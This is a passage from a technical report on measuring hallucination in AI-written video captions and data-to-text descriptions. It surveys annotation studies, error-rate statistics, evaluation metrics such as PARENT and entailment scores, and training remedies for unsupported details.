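A factual error here is something visible that the caption states wrongly, such as a person, object, action or number. The last two columns come from the timelines, so a model can have more captions with factual errors than overviews that needed correcting. Annotators found factual errors in 33.9% of all captions when they read the timelines window by window, but in only 23.3% when they read just the overviews. Of the overviews they accepted whole, 35.1% belonged to a caption with at least one faulty window. The timelines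 contain more text and therefore more chances for error, but Khedia and colleagues suspect that people reading a whole paragraph also let through errors that don't change the general picture.

Some of the mistakes were serious. In one household clip, a person sprinkles liquid from a bottle onto a cloth and wipes a tiled wall. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook the person's two hands for two people and described them squeezing and twisting the fabric together. The annotator had to change 58 of the overview's 77 words.

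Models have improved since 2023, when Liu and Wan's students found errors in nearly nine paragraphs out of ten. The two studies can't be compared exactly, because the earlier videos ran for minutes and the rules differed. The differences between the six newer models are also less certain than they look in the table. After correcting for the number of comparisons, only 4 of the 15 pairs of models differ by more than chance could explain, and all four include Qwen3.8-27B. Only one person annotated each caption, so nobody knows how often two annotators would have agreed.

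Other tests of recent models give very different numbers, even for the same model. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Gemini 3 Pro on two of them. VCapsBench uses the caption alone to answer questions about the video, and 15.4% of the answers were inconsistent with the correct ones. DREAM-1K extracts the events from a caption and measures precision, the share that match a reference description, which was 42.7%. Much of this gap probably comes from the unsettled cases, because DREAM-1K lowers the precision of a caption that includes a real event missing from the reference, while VCapsBench does not penalize it.

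The largest version of the open model Qwen3-VL had a similar inconsistency rate (16.1%) but lower precision (29.5%). Its weakness was clearer on the EventHallusion videos that show rare events throughout, where its descriptions matched the annotated event in 39% of videos, compared with 65% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The caption scores in *Molmo2* need similar care. They are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's statements that the human captions support) with recall (the share of the human statements that the model covers):

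F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 36.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 26.0 and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had 26.7. These scores don't give an error rate, because F1 combines precision and recall. A short caption that is nearly always right, with 90% precision and 22.5% recall, has the same F1 of 36 as a caption that is wrong or unverifiable most of the time, with 36% precision and 36% recall. *OmniCapBench* (2026) reports precision and recall separately, which is more helpful for judging false statements.

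*CapRiCorn-1K* (2026) found that Gemini's captions got only slightly worse as videos grew longer, while open models got much worse and had particular trouble referring to the same person consistently. None of these tests includes Gemini 4, GPT-6 or the Claude models released since Sonnet 4.5, so the newest systems may well do better. Until they are tested, it is reasonable to expect that between a quarter and a half of 80-word descriptions of short, silent clips will need some correction. Persuasive copy probably needs at least as much, because it makes more claims that a camera can't confirm.

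### Choosing a sample and reading the result

A published error rate is a poor substitute for counting errors in descriptions of one's own videos, because the content of the clips alone can change the rate a lot. In the study by Khedia and colleagues, annotators accepted 72.6% of overviews for clips of people and activities but 54.5% for domestic scenes.

The team first defines the set of videos the error rate should describe, such as all the product videos that sellers uploaded last month, and then draws videos from that set at random. If it also needs a figure for a small category, such as shoes, it draws extra videos from that category, reports their error rate separately, and weights them back to their true share in the overall rate. Before generating any descriptions, it fixes the model version, the prompt and the frame sampling. It keeps the first output for every video, because replacing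 descriptions that look bad would make the measured error rate too low.

People then label the sentences one at a time with the video open, since mistakes are easier to miss when reading the caption as a whole. Two people should label part of the sample without seeing each other's work, so that the team can calculate alpha. Having a second person review the first one's labels provides much weaker evidence that the labels are reliable. In the Deccan AI study, reviewers who could see the original verdicts changed only 20 out of 1,143.

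A judge model can't yet do this job unsupervised. Khedia and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the videos and asked it to list the defects in each caption. Given one accepted and one rejected caption, it found fewer defects in the accepted one only about 56% of the time. It also found the fewest defects in Gemini's captions, and a second judge, Kimi K3, found fewer in Kimi's. Researchers have begun to test such judges systematically, for instance with the 2,000 labelled examples in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026).

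Suppose the labellers check 200 sentences and find errors in 30. The estimated rate p is 30/200, or 15%, but another 200 sentences would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the team repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For n independent sentences, a simple approximation is

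p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With these numbers:

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.15 ± 0.049

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 20%.

Errors in sentences from the same caption tend to occur together. A model that mistakes two hands for two people will repeat the mistake in every sentence about them. Khedia and colleagues looked at 250 captions with exactly four windows each. Annotators had rejected a third of these windows. If the rejections had been independent, about 54 captions would have had no rejected windows and 4 would have had all four rejected. The actual counts were 107 and 34, which imply a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between windows of the same caption.

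Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the estimate. For m sentences per caption with a correlation of ρ, it is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If the 200 sentences came from 50 captions of four sentences each, and ρ were 0.4, the design effect would be 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2. The 200 sentences would give about as much information as 91 independent ones. The margin of error would grow by a factor of √2.2, from 4.9 to 7.3 percentage points, and the interval would become about 8% to 22%.

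Labelling one sentence from each of 200 captions would avoid the problem, but someone would have to watch four times as many videos. Watching usually takes longer than labelling, so checking whole captions is often better, as long as the team uses the wider interval.

The same formulas give the sample size needed for a desired margin of error. At an error rate near 15%, a margin of 3 percentage points requires about 540 independent sentences, or about 1,200 sentences if they come from four-sentence captions. Halving the margin requires four times as many sentences.

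Comparing two systems takes more data than most people expect. If one prompt produces errors in 15% of 200 sentences and another in 10%, the difference is 5 points with a margin of about 6.5, even if every sentence is independent, so the second prompt might be no better. Running both prompts on the same videos usually narrows the margin, because a difficult clip tends to raise both error rates, but the margin has to be calculated from the differences on each video.

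The simple formula fails when errors are very rare. If the labellers found none in 200 sentences, it would give an error rate of 0% with no margin, even though a sample of that size can't rule out rare errors. A common rule for this case sets the upper limit on the true rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence, where n is the number of independent sentences. That limit is 1.5% for 200 independent sentences and about 3.3% if clustering reduces them to the equivalent of 91.

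## Measuring how often text written from tables and attributes is wrong

A record has a fixed number of cells, and a program can read all of them. To check "The brand is Adidas", it looks up the brand field and compares its value with "Adidas". It can also easily find claims the record doesn't support, such as a mention of a zip when no field lists one. With a video, confirming that something is absent can require watching all of it.

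That works for claims that repeat a cell, but reports also contain claims that have to be worked out. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, give many examples from computer-written basketball reports. The data for a game list the points scored in each quarter, so a half-time score takes two additions, and "out-scored" also takes a comparison. "Double-double" means that a player reaches ten in exactly two of five statistics, but the systems they studied nearly always misused the term. "A strong first half" has no exact definition. The record of one game also lacks the data needed for the next fixture or for trends across games, such as a player's average for the season so far. Some inferences are only nearly certain. A home game for the Memphis Grizzlies is almost always in Memphis, but a field that contains only "home"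 doesn't prove it.

### Marking every error by hand

In Thomson and Reiter's procedure, three people who know basketball read each report, look up what happened in the game, and mark every wrong word or phrase. They sort the errors into wrong numbers, wrong names, wrong words, context errors, claims they can't check, and anything else. A context error is literally true but misleading. If a report names the Grizzlies' leading scorer and then Isaiah Thomas, who "added" 15 points, readers will assume that Thomas plays for the Grizzlies, but he played against them in that game.

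Some sentences can be corrected in more than one way. Suppose a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds that belonged to Solomon Hill. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Annotators must choose the correction with the fewest changes, here the name, because otherwise the error count would depend on the annotator.

Annotation is slow and expensive. Each annotator needs 20 to 30 minutes for a report of about 300 words, and the three together cost about $30 per report. Eighteen people took the qualifying task, which was to find at least 70% of the known errors in one report. Ten made no effort, and only three ended up doing the job. Those three agreed well on the type of error (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha). But for about a quarter of the errors whose type at least two annotators agreed on, one of the three had marked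 nothing, usually through oversight, so a single careful reader will miss some errors.

Thomson and Reiter found 418 errors in 21 sports reports written by three neural systems of the time, about 20 per report. Of these errors, 184 were wrong numbers, 105 were wrong names and 80 were other wrong words. They think sports reports should have fewer than one error per report to be publishable.

The error counts measure factuality, because they include only statements that are actually false. The systems had no data about the next game, so any sentence about it was a guess, but it counted as an error only if the guess was wrong. To measure faithfulness, a team can keep the rest of the procedure, but it has to show annotators the same record the model received and label sentences like these unsupported, even when they are true.

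Researchers could then test cheaper methods against these annotations. One established metric used a trained model to extract facts from the text and compare them with the table. Text generators had scored above 90% on it, yet it detected only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, then ran a competition to find better methods. The best fully automatic entry found 69% of the mistakes, and 76% of those it flagged were real. One human annotator, using software that highlighted suspicious words, found 84% of the mistakes, and 88% of those flagged were real.

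The automatic entries together missed 84 of the 622 mistakes, and only 27 of those were simple ones, such as a wrong name. Another 26 involved comparisons between teams, such as a report that the Nets were "out-scoring" the Kings 28–28. Fourteen were claims about "the only other" player to reach some figure. To verify such a claim, a checker must find every player who reached the figure and confirm that the text has already mentioned the others. These entries are older than today's language models, so the percentages are out of date, but derived claims are still harder to check than copied ones.

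### PARENT, an overlap score that consults the table

BLEU ignores the record. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, devised PARENT to use it alongside the reference text. It splits the generated text into phrases of one to four words and gives each phrase g a credit between 0 and 1:

credit(g) = p + (1 − p) × w(g)

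Here p is 0 if the phrase doesn't appear in the reference and 1 if it does, or a fraction if the text repeats it more often than the reference does. In the simplest version, w(g) is the share of the phrase's words that occur in the table.

Their example is a short biography of the drummer Michael Dahlquist. The table contains his dates, his occupation and his birthplace (Seattle, Washington). The reference calls him a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, although the table doesn't mention the band. Three generated texts differ only in how they end:

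| Ending | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| a drummer | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU scores the false ending higher because it resembles the reference. PARENT gives "Grateful Dead" no credit because it appears in neither the reference nor the table. It gives "Seattle, Washington" full credit because both words are in the table, even though the phrase is not in the reference. "From Seattle" gets half credit.

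PARENT's precision is the average of these credits. Its recall measures how much of the table and the reference the text covers, with little weight on reference phrases that the table doesn't support, so a text loses little by leaving out Silkworm. The final score combines precision and recall. Correcting for unsupported reference phrases matters in practice because 62% of the reference texts in the biography collection contain something that isn't in the table.

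To test PARENT, people compared pairs of texts written from 1,100 tables. Across four types of system, PARENT had a correlation of 0.91 with their preferences, against 0.55 for BLEU. On single pairs, it picked the text that people preferred only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It can help to rank systems, but it isn't reliable enough to judge whether a particular text is fit to publish.

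PARENT also checks words without checking how they fit together. If a table lists cotton trousers and polyester shorts, a text that swaps the two materials scores almost as well as a correct one because all its words are still in the table. The score that Zhang and colleagues use for E-MMAD, which matches copy against the listing's attributes, is similar. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025), a study of training for faithfulness, reports only PARENT's recall, which measures omissions and doesn't fall when a false sentence is added.

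### Entailment scores and the diffusion study

Duong and colleagues use entailment scores for their main results. An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first establishes the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For table-to-text, the first text is the flattened record and the second is the generated description. In one of their examples, a patient record lists a diagnosis of pneumonia and "antibiotics" as the treatment. A description that mentions amoxicillin is plausible, since amoxicillin is commonly used for pneumonia, but the record doesn't entail it.

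Merimi and colleagues used such a score to study diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They used ToTTo, a collection of Wikipedia tables in which a few cells are highlighted and described in a sentence written by a person. They tested two diffusion models, MDLM and the larger LLaDA, and two older left-to-right models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, on 500 tables. Each prompt included 0, 1, 3, 5 or 10 worked examples. They also fine-tuned a copy of LLaDA on 5,000 tables.

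Examples in the prompt made LLaDA's text more like the human descriptions and less faithful to the cells. Going from no examples to five raised its BLEU score from 11.3 to 22.0 but lowered its mean entailment probability from 0.78 to 0.52. The fine-tuned copy had the highest BLEU score, 24.2 with one example, but its mean entailment probability in that setting was only 0.36, compared with 0.62 for the original. One likely reason is that some human descriptions name people who aren't in the highlighted cells, so a model that imitates them learns to add names.

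With three examples in the prompt, the setting that people checked by hand, the results were:

| Model | BLEU | Mean entailment | Faithful, by human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.9 | 0.30 | 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 4.0 | 0.31 | 0% |
| LLaDA | 21.8 | 0.62 | 47% |
| LLaDA, fine-tuned | 23.3 | 0.53 | 27% |

The original LLaDA scored higher than the fine-tuned copy on entailment and in the human evaluation, but lower on BLEU. The human evidence is weak, because the percentages amount to 14 and 8 faithful outputs out of 30, a gap that could be due to chance. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion, because LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, while GPT-Neo, the larger of the left-to-right models it was compared with, has 1.3 billion.

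The entailment score also has problems. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-2 scored 0.52, the same as LLaDA with five examples, although GPT-2's BLEU score was 3.5. Nobody labelled those outputs, but a model that only repeated the table would score well on entailment without producing useful text. The score also doesn't reliably separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones. In one case, the cells contained a year, a film and a role, and both versions of LLaDA added an actor's name. Nothing in the cells confirmed or ruled out that name, but the entailment model put the probability of contradiction above 0.999.

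### Programs that check statements against the table

A program can do the arithmetic that overlap scores leave out and entailment models may get wrong, but someone has to write a new program for each new statement. In STAT-TO-TEXT, the test that Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, the language model writes both the statement and the program.

GPT-5.5 first invented 100 tables on subjects such as health care and sport, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns. Four open models then wrote 20 statements about each table, using words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". These words have exact conditions. If R is the set of rows a statement is about and S the set of rows with the stated property, then

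most(R, S) is true when |R ∩ S| > ½ |R|

One statement about a table of patients was that most of those over 60 had cholesterol above 200. This was false, because three of the six patients over 60 did.

In the second step, the same model received its statements and the column headings, but not the cells, and wrote a Python function to test each statement. Without the values, it couldn't fit the test to the answer. Software then ran the functions on the full table, and each returned true or false with a short explanation.

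To validate these verdicts, Eida and colleagues labelled the statements for 30 randomly chosen tables per model by hand, which comes to 2,400 statements.

| Model | Tables left of 100 | True, by program | True, by program (labelled sample) | True, by human label (same sample) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 48.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
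| GPT-OSS 20B | 78 | 87.3% | 89.0% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 95 | 93.8% | 94.3% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

The programs' results differed from people's judgments on 211 statements. The programs rejected 172 true statements and accepted 39 false ones. About 2% of the statements that passed were false, while 28% of those that failed were true. For a publisher, rejecting a true statement is less harmful than accepting a false one, since it means losing a correct sentence or having someone spend a minute checking it.

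Many of the bad verdicts came from the smallest model. Some of its functions treated "most" as "all" and rejected a statement because of a single exception. Others found no violations and returned "false" anyway.

Leaving out the missing tables makes the results look better than they should. Some models used up their token limit while reasoning and wrote no statements, and some scripts failed to run. GPT-OSS 20B lost 22 tables in these ways. If every statement about those tables counted as a failure, its accuracy would drop from 87% to 68%, about level with Llama 3.1 70B counted the same way. A team that uses this method should report both the error rate and the number of texts it could not check.

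Nearly all the statements, even the smallest model's, used only columns and values that were in the table. About half of the smallest model's statements were still false, and a score based on matching words would have passed many of them. Checking statements with a program has a different limitation, because it doesn't measure whether a true statement is worth making. For example, the program passed a statement that all patients with a diastolic blood pressure of 91 were non-smokers, although only one patient had that reading.

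### Error rates from 2024 to 2026

Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, measured errors in text from an earlier generation of models. They downloaded 100 new test records from each of five sources, including weather forecasts, phone specifications and ice-hockey results, so that the records could not have been in the models' training data. Hired annotators marked wrong words as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other. For example, "Available in black color" is misleading if the record lists black, blue and grey.

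Between 76% and 86% of the texts by three open models with 7 billion parameters contained at least one error, as did 61% of those by GPT-3.5. The errors in texts written from short sets of Wikidata facts were mostly unsupported additions, about one per text, while texts written from long weather tables had more than eight errors each.

A GPT-4 judge with similar instructions was harsher and found errors in 89% to 94% of the open models' texts. It marked about a fifth of all words, as the people did, but both marked only 6% of words. Their totals for each type of record agreed much better. Such a judge may be good enough to compare systems, but it would often point an editor to the wrong words. The four categories remain in use, for example in the judge prompt of *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026).

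Larger models now do far better on short records. Kochelka and colleagues' judge model, Kimi K3, also sorted errors into six kinds. For the two largest models, each kind appeared in at most 1.3% of texts, and at most about 4% of texts contained any error. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Kimi graded more generously than people did on the 648 texts that both graded.

The study's apparent results also depended on the choice of judge. With Kimi as the judge, putting false values into the records lowered faithfulness by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The drop was 0.18 points for the same texts with a weaker judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which was enough to suggest a real problem when there was hardly one.

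Statements that need calculation are still more likely to be wrong than copied facts. In STAT-TO-TEXT, human annotators labelled 3.5% of GPT-OSS 120B's statements false. If errors were independent, about half of its sets of 20 statements would contain at least one error. None of these studies tests a leading commercial model on a long record, so the error rate is unknown for a current system that writes, say, a season review from full statistics.

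### Four statements about five products

Here is an invented table of sweatpants sales:

| Product | Material | Price ($) | Sold in May | Sold in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | cotton | 40 | 100 | 120 |
| Trail | polyester | 55 | 80 | 60 |
| Studio | cotton | 35 | 150 | 150 |
| Sprint | polyester | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Lounge | cotton | 30 | 120 | 90 |

Suppose a model writes four statements about it. The overlap column below roughly approximates PARENT's precision by counting the content words in each statement that occur in the table, ignoring the reference text. The entailment column is a guess at how a typical entailment model would judge each statement.

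| Statement | Correct label | Human marking | Overlap | Entailment | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Trail has a price of $60 | contradicted | wrong number | 3 of 3 | probably rejects | false: 55 |
| Total sales fell by 2% from May to June | supported | no error | 2 of 6 | probably rejects | true: 500 to 490 |
| The Sprint was the only product that sold more in June than in May | contradicted | wrong word | 5 of 7 | may accept | false: the Court did too |
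| The Studio is a favourite with students | unsupported | not checkable | 1 of 3 | probably rejects | no column to test |

Overlap gives the two contradicted statements the highest scores, and the only true statement scores no higher than the invented one about students. A reference text that mentioned the 2% fall would raise the true statement's score, but someone would need to have written that text already. The entailment model has to add up two columns to accept the second statement and take the Court into account to reject the third.

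The program gets the first three statements right if the script is sound. A badly written script might search for 60 anywhere in the Trail's row, find the June sales, and pass the wrong price. The fourth statement cannot be tested, because the table contains nothing about who buys the trousers. The scripts in STAT-TO-TEXT return only true or false, and a model that has to choose might take "favourite" to mean "best-selling", find that the Studio sold the most in both months, and return true. A safer script would also be able to return "cannot test", and would list the columns used for every verdict so that a person could spot the substitution.

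## When the requested text says more than the source contains

Models learn to invent details, such as the Studio's popularity with students, mostly from their training texts. A copywriter may have handled the product, read its label or talked to the seller, and some of that knowledge goes into the copy. The training example pairs that copy with only a video or a short record. The model has to predict every word from that source, including words the source doesn't determine.

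### Two shoes that look alike

Suppose that two brands of shoe, A and B, look the same on video. In the training data, 60% of the videos show A and 40% show B, and every text correctly names the brand. Training lowers a model's log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. If the model gives brand A probability q for all these videos, its average loss is

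loss(q) = −0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when q is 0.6. A model that put 99% on brand A would have a loss of 1.85, because its loss on each B shoe would be very high. The best-fitting model therefore gives A 60% and B 40%, whichever shoe is in the video.

If the decoding procedure always picks the likelier brand, the model writes A every time and is wrong for 40% of the shoes. If it samples from the probabilities, the model can write B for an A shoe or A for a B shoe:

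0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%

More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, since it would only confirm the 60%. Correcting the texts wouldn't help either, because they contain no mistakes.

Now suppose that 70% of the texts omit the brand, equally often for both shoes. The best-fitting model omits it with probability 0.70, writes A with probability 0.18 and writes B with probability 0.12. Sampling gives the wrong brand in

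0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 14.4%

of texts. Picking the likeliest continuation leaves the brand out and makes no error.

| Training data | Likeliest continuation | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Every text names the brand | 40% wrong | 48% wrong |
| 70% of texts omit the brand | brand omitted | 14.4% wrong |
| The input includes a correct brand field | 0% wrong | 0% wrong |

The last row assumes that the model has learned to use the field. A brand field removes the uncertainty in the source, but a model can still copy it incorrectly or ignore it. *Stick to Facts* (2025), which covers product descriptions written from attribute keywords, gives an example in which a description of jeans gets the brand and style wrong.

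Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Such a model can also be used as a checker that judges whether a proposed answer is right. If each question has one right answer and one wrong one, and right and wrong proposals are equally common, a model that must answer errs at least as often as the best such checker. For the shoes, the best checker always accepts A and rejects B, and is wrong 40% of the time, the same as a model that always writes A.

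A later analysis of facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This suggests that a model will be much more reliable about what three stripes mean than about the pocket fastening on an obscure brand of trousers. A model can still avoid inventing facts by declining to answer or, in product copy, leaving the detail out.

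### How often reference texts go beyond their sources

Real training data often resembles the first row of the table. In the biography collection WikiBio, for example, 62% of the reference texts go beyond their tables. Dhingra and colleagues got that figure by having three people judge each text and taking the majority view. Agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.30) because the judges differed over what a reader could reasonably infer. When people compared the texts for naturalness, faithfulness and information, they preferred the best model's biographies to the references.

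RotoWire pairs basketball box scores with reports by professional journalists. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (Wang, 2020) found that about 40% of the reports' content had no direct match in the box score. In 30 reports checked by hand, 44% of the unmatched sentences drew on past games, for example to mention a career high, and 21% were about the schedule. The rest combined several players' figures, described moments within the game or drew conclusions from the statistics. A model trained on these reports learns to mention the next game. As an example of the resulting errors, Wang cites a model's statement that the Houston Rockets won "on the road" when they had played at home.

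Short texts can also include facts missing from their source. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, checked 300 headlines against the news text supplied with them and found that 35% required information missing from that text. One headline gave Thursday as the day of a Microsoft release, although the supplied text gave no day.

The match is looser still when the training text for a video is a transcript of its own narration. *HowTo100M* (2019), a large collection of narrated instructional videos, pairs each line of subtitles with the few seconds of footage in which it is spoken. In 51% of 400 pairs, at least one object or action from the subtitle was visible. Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022) annotated ten hours of the same collection in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*. Only 30% of the spoken sentences matched anything shown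 in the video, and only 15% matched what was on screen as they were spoken. Presenters talk about how the food tastes, or explain a step before they do it.

Captions written to describe a video are better, but many still contain inventions. For *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) had experienced annotators examine just over 20 captions from each of eight collections. They counted hallucination as a frequent problem if it affected more than 15% of the captions. Four collections exceeded that level: ActivityNet Captions, which people wrote, and ShareGPT4Video, UltraVideo and VDC, which models wrote (for VDC, Cen and colleagues infer this from the style). Liu and Wan took most of their videos from ActivityNet, so some of the habits they counted in 2023 may have come from the human captions.

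### Length, requested detail and persuasive style

Longer texts leave more room for details that aren't in the source, whether a model or a person writes them. The captions in MSR-VTT, an older video collection, are about ten words long, and Cen and colleagues did not find frequent hallucination in them. ActivityNet's annotators had to write at least three sentences, and its captions average about 50 words. Invented details were more common there, especially about people and positions, apparently because the annotators were trying to include more.

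But length alone doesn't cause invention. Experts wrote the captions in TUNA-Bench, which are about 200 words long, and hallucination was not a frequent problem. ARGUS found a weak link between length and hallucination, and Khedia and colleagues found none. These results also suggest that a long text can be accurate if its writer has enough to report.

What the prompt asks for may matter more. In the shoe example with 70% omission, adding "mention the brand" to the prompt means the model can no longer safely omit it, and the error rate goes back to 40% or 48%. UltraVideo is a similar case with real prompts. Its developers asked a model for nine captions of each video, including one on theme and one on atmosphere, and had a second model merge them into a summary. The summaries describe general scenes well, but they often include phrases such as "inspire awe and wonder", which another viewer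 might dispute.

Persuasive text is expected to be long, describe benefits and appeal to readers. When Zhang and colleagues introduced E-MMAD, they warned that captioning methods that do well on plain descriptions often make factual errors in the freer language of advertising. In *Automatic Product Copywriting for E-Commerce*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2021) describe a system at the online retailer JD.com that learned from professional copy and produced 2.53 million product descriptions in about seven months. One draft wrongly described the iPhone 11 as having a pop-up camera. They call such errors rare but give no rate, and they added rules that compare product words and numbers with a dictionary for each product category.

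A newer study, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), suggests that hallucination comes more from the training texts than from the instruction to persuade. It compares property listings written by estate agents, by a model fine-tuned on human listings, and by a system called AI Realtor. AI Realtor receives facts such as the price and number of bathrooms directly, and uses predicted features mainly to decide what to emphasise. All three were meant to sell, but the human listings and those from the fine-tuned model contained more hallucination than AI Realtor's. Fine-tuning on human listings seemed to make the model lose its tendency to copy facts from the prompt. Duong and colleagues likewise say that models fine-tuned for a specific field often add information.

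The property test covers only listed attributes that a description mentions, so an invented sea view might not count as an error. Some of the errors it counted were vague wording that, according to the study, may not be hallucination, although some buyers complained about it.

*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) reports lower error rates for an e-commerce advertising system that writes from current product data. The system also uses rules for each advertising channel and a judge model, so the improvement can't be credited to the product data alone.

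### Scores that reward a guess

Later stages of training could teach a model to leave out claims it has no basis for, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests encourage guessing instead. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, so a model always does at least as well by guessing.

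Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and charge a matching penalty for mistakes. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model that is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For the shoes, p is 0.6 if the model writes brand A:

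| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for writing A | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | name the brand |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | name the brand |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | omit it |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | omit it |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the third row, but its formula gives 3.)

The argument also applies to descriptions, where abstaining means leaving a detail out. A test that measures only omissions rewards a brand guessed correctly but doesn't penalize a wrong one. Word-overlap scores can be worse. In the drummer example from Dhingra and colleagues, BLEU scored the biography with the wrong band higher than the one with no band.

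Kalai and colleagues argue from the incentives in the scoring rules and don't test how much different rules would reduce invented details. A team can still apply the idea to its own product copy by deciding how many correct details it would omit to avoid including a false one. If it would omit nine, the model should include a detail only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

### Removing or rewriting unsupported text

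The most direct remedy is to remove unsupported details from the training texts. In the shoe example with 70% omission, deleting every text that names a brand would leave only texts without one, so the model would stop naming brands. If every text named the brand, deleting them would leave nothing to train on.

RotoWire is close to that second case, so Wang cut passages instead of whole reports. Software compared the numbers in each report with the box score. It kept each run of sentences about a player or team in which at least one number matched, and deleted the rest. The average report shrank from 334 words to 206.

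Wang then trained three existing models on the trimmed reports. The share of extracted statistics that agreed with the box score rose by 2.7 points on average, and for the simplest model it rose from 74.8% to 79.9%. That model's coverage of the facts selected in the human reports fell slightly, from 36.2% to 33.4%, and another model began producing repetitive, template-like summaries. The agreement measure covers only statistics that software can compare with the table, so it wouldn't show whether the models had stopped inventing fixtures, the problem this kind of trimming should help with most.

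A filter can also select for the wrong property. For E-MMAD, Zhang and colleagues began with nearly 1.3 million listings and kept those whose copy used more than five words from the attribute list. After further checks by 25 professional copywriters, about 121,000 remained. The word filter ensures that the copy uses the record but doesn't limit what else the copy can contain, so the sweatpants listing passed with "breathable" in it.

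Strict filtering may leave too little data. In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) trained a model on only the cleanest fifth of WikiBio. The model had almost the same PARENT precision as one trained on all the data (76.3 against 75.9), but lower recall (37.7 against 42.0) and a lower BLEU score (31.9 against 41.0).

*Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) concludes that cleaning works on moderately noisy data, such as the E2E restaurant descriptions, but that some cleaning methods need a lot of expert labour and don't transfer easily to another subject. Carefully collected data can also contain unsupported details. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* lists ToTTo among the clean datasets, but Merimi and colleagues found that some of its descriptions name people who aren't in the highlighted cells.

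Rewriting text keeps more of the data than deleting it. An editor could change "a pretty comfy and breathable skin feel" to "a comfy feel" and keep the rest of the sweatpants copy. Cutting phrases automatically is riskier because it can easily leave ungrammatical sentences in the model's training data.

*Multi-Sentence Grounding for Long-term Instructional Video* (2023) replaces raw narration with short descriptions of each step, then matches each one to a stretch of footage. In its example, most of the descriptions fit the footage much better than the narration did. The method still matched two sentences about toast to the wrong part of the video, partly because something blocked the view and partly because taking toast out looks much like turning it over.

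The other way to make the input match the text is to add the missing facts to the input. Wang also did this for the enlarged version of RotoWire, calculating team totals and half-time differences that the original tables lacked. The share of numbers in the reports that software could match to the table rose only from 72% to 74%, because most of the missing material concerned other games or events during play.

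### Marking examples or skipping them

Filippova's main method keeps every training text and labels it by how much it adds. The simplest score is the share of a text's words that don't occur in its source:

score = 1 − (words in both text and source) / (words in text)

Software sorts the examples into five groups by score and starts each input with a tag for its group. After training, the model always receives the tag for the cleanest group. In the shoe example, texts that name a brand would get a different tag from texts that omit it, so the "clean" tag would make the model leave the brand out.

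Word overlap unfairly penalises paraphrases and obvious inferences, such as "footballer" for a man whose record lists only his clubs. A second score avoids this by comparing the predictions of two models, one that receives the source and one that doesn't. If the model without the source predicts a word better, and the model with the source would have chosen a different word, the source probably doesn't support it. For example, if the text is "a French writer" but the record lists only the profession, the model with the source predicts "writer" after "a" and gives "French" a low probability.

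People rated 200 biographies from each model:

| Training method | Faithful | Table cells covered | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 51% | 4.5 | 41.0 |
| Tags from word overlap | 76% | 4.3 | 36.5 |
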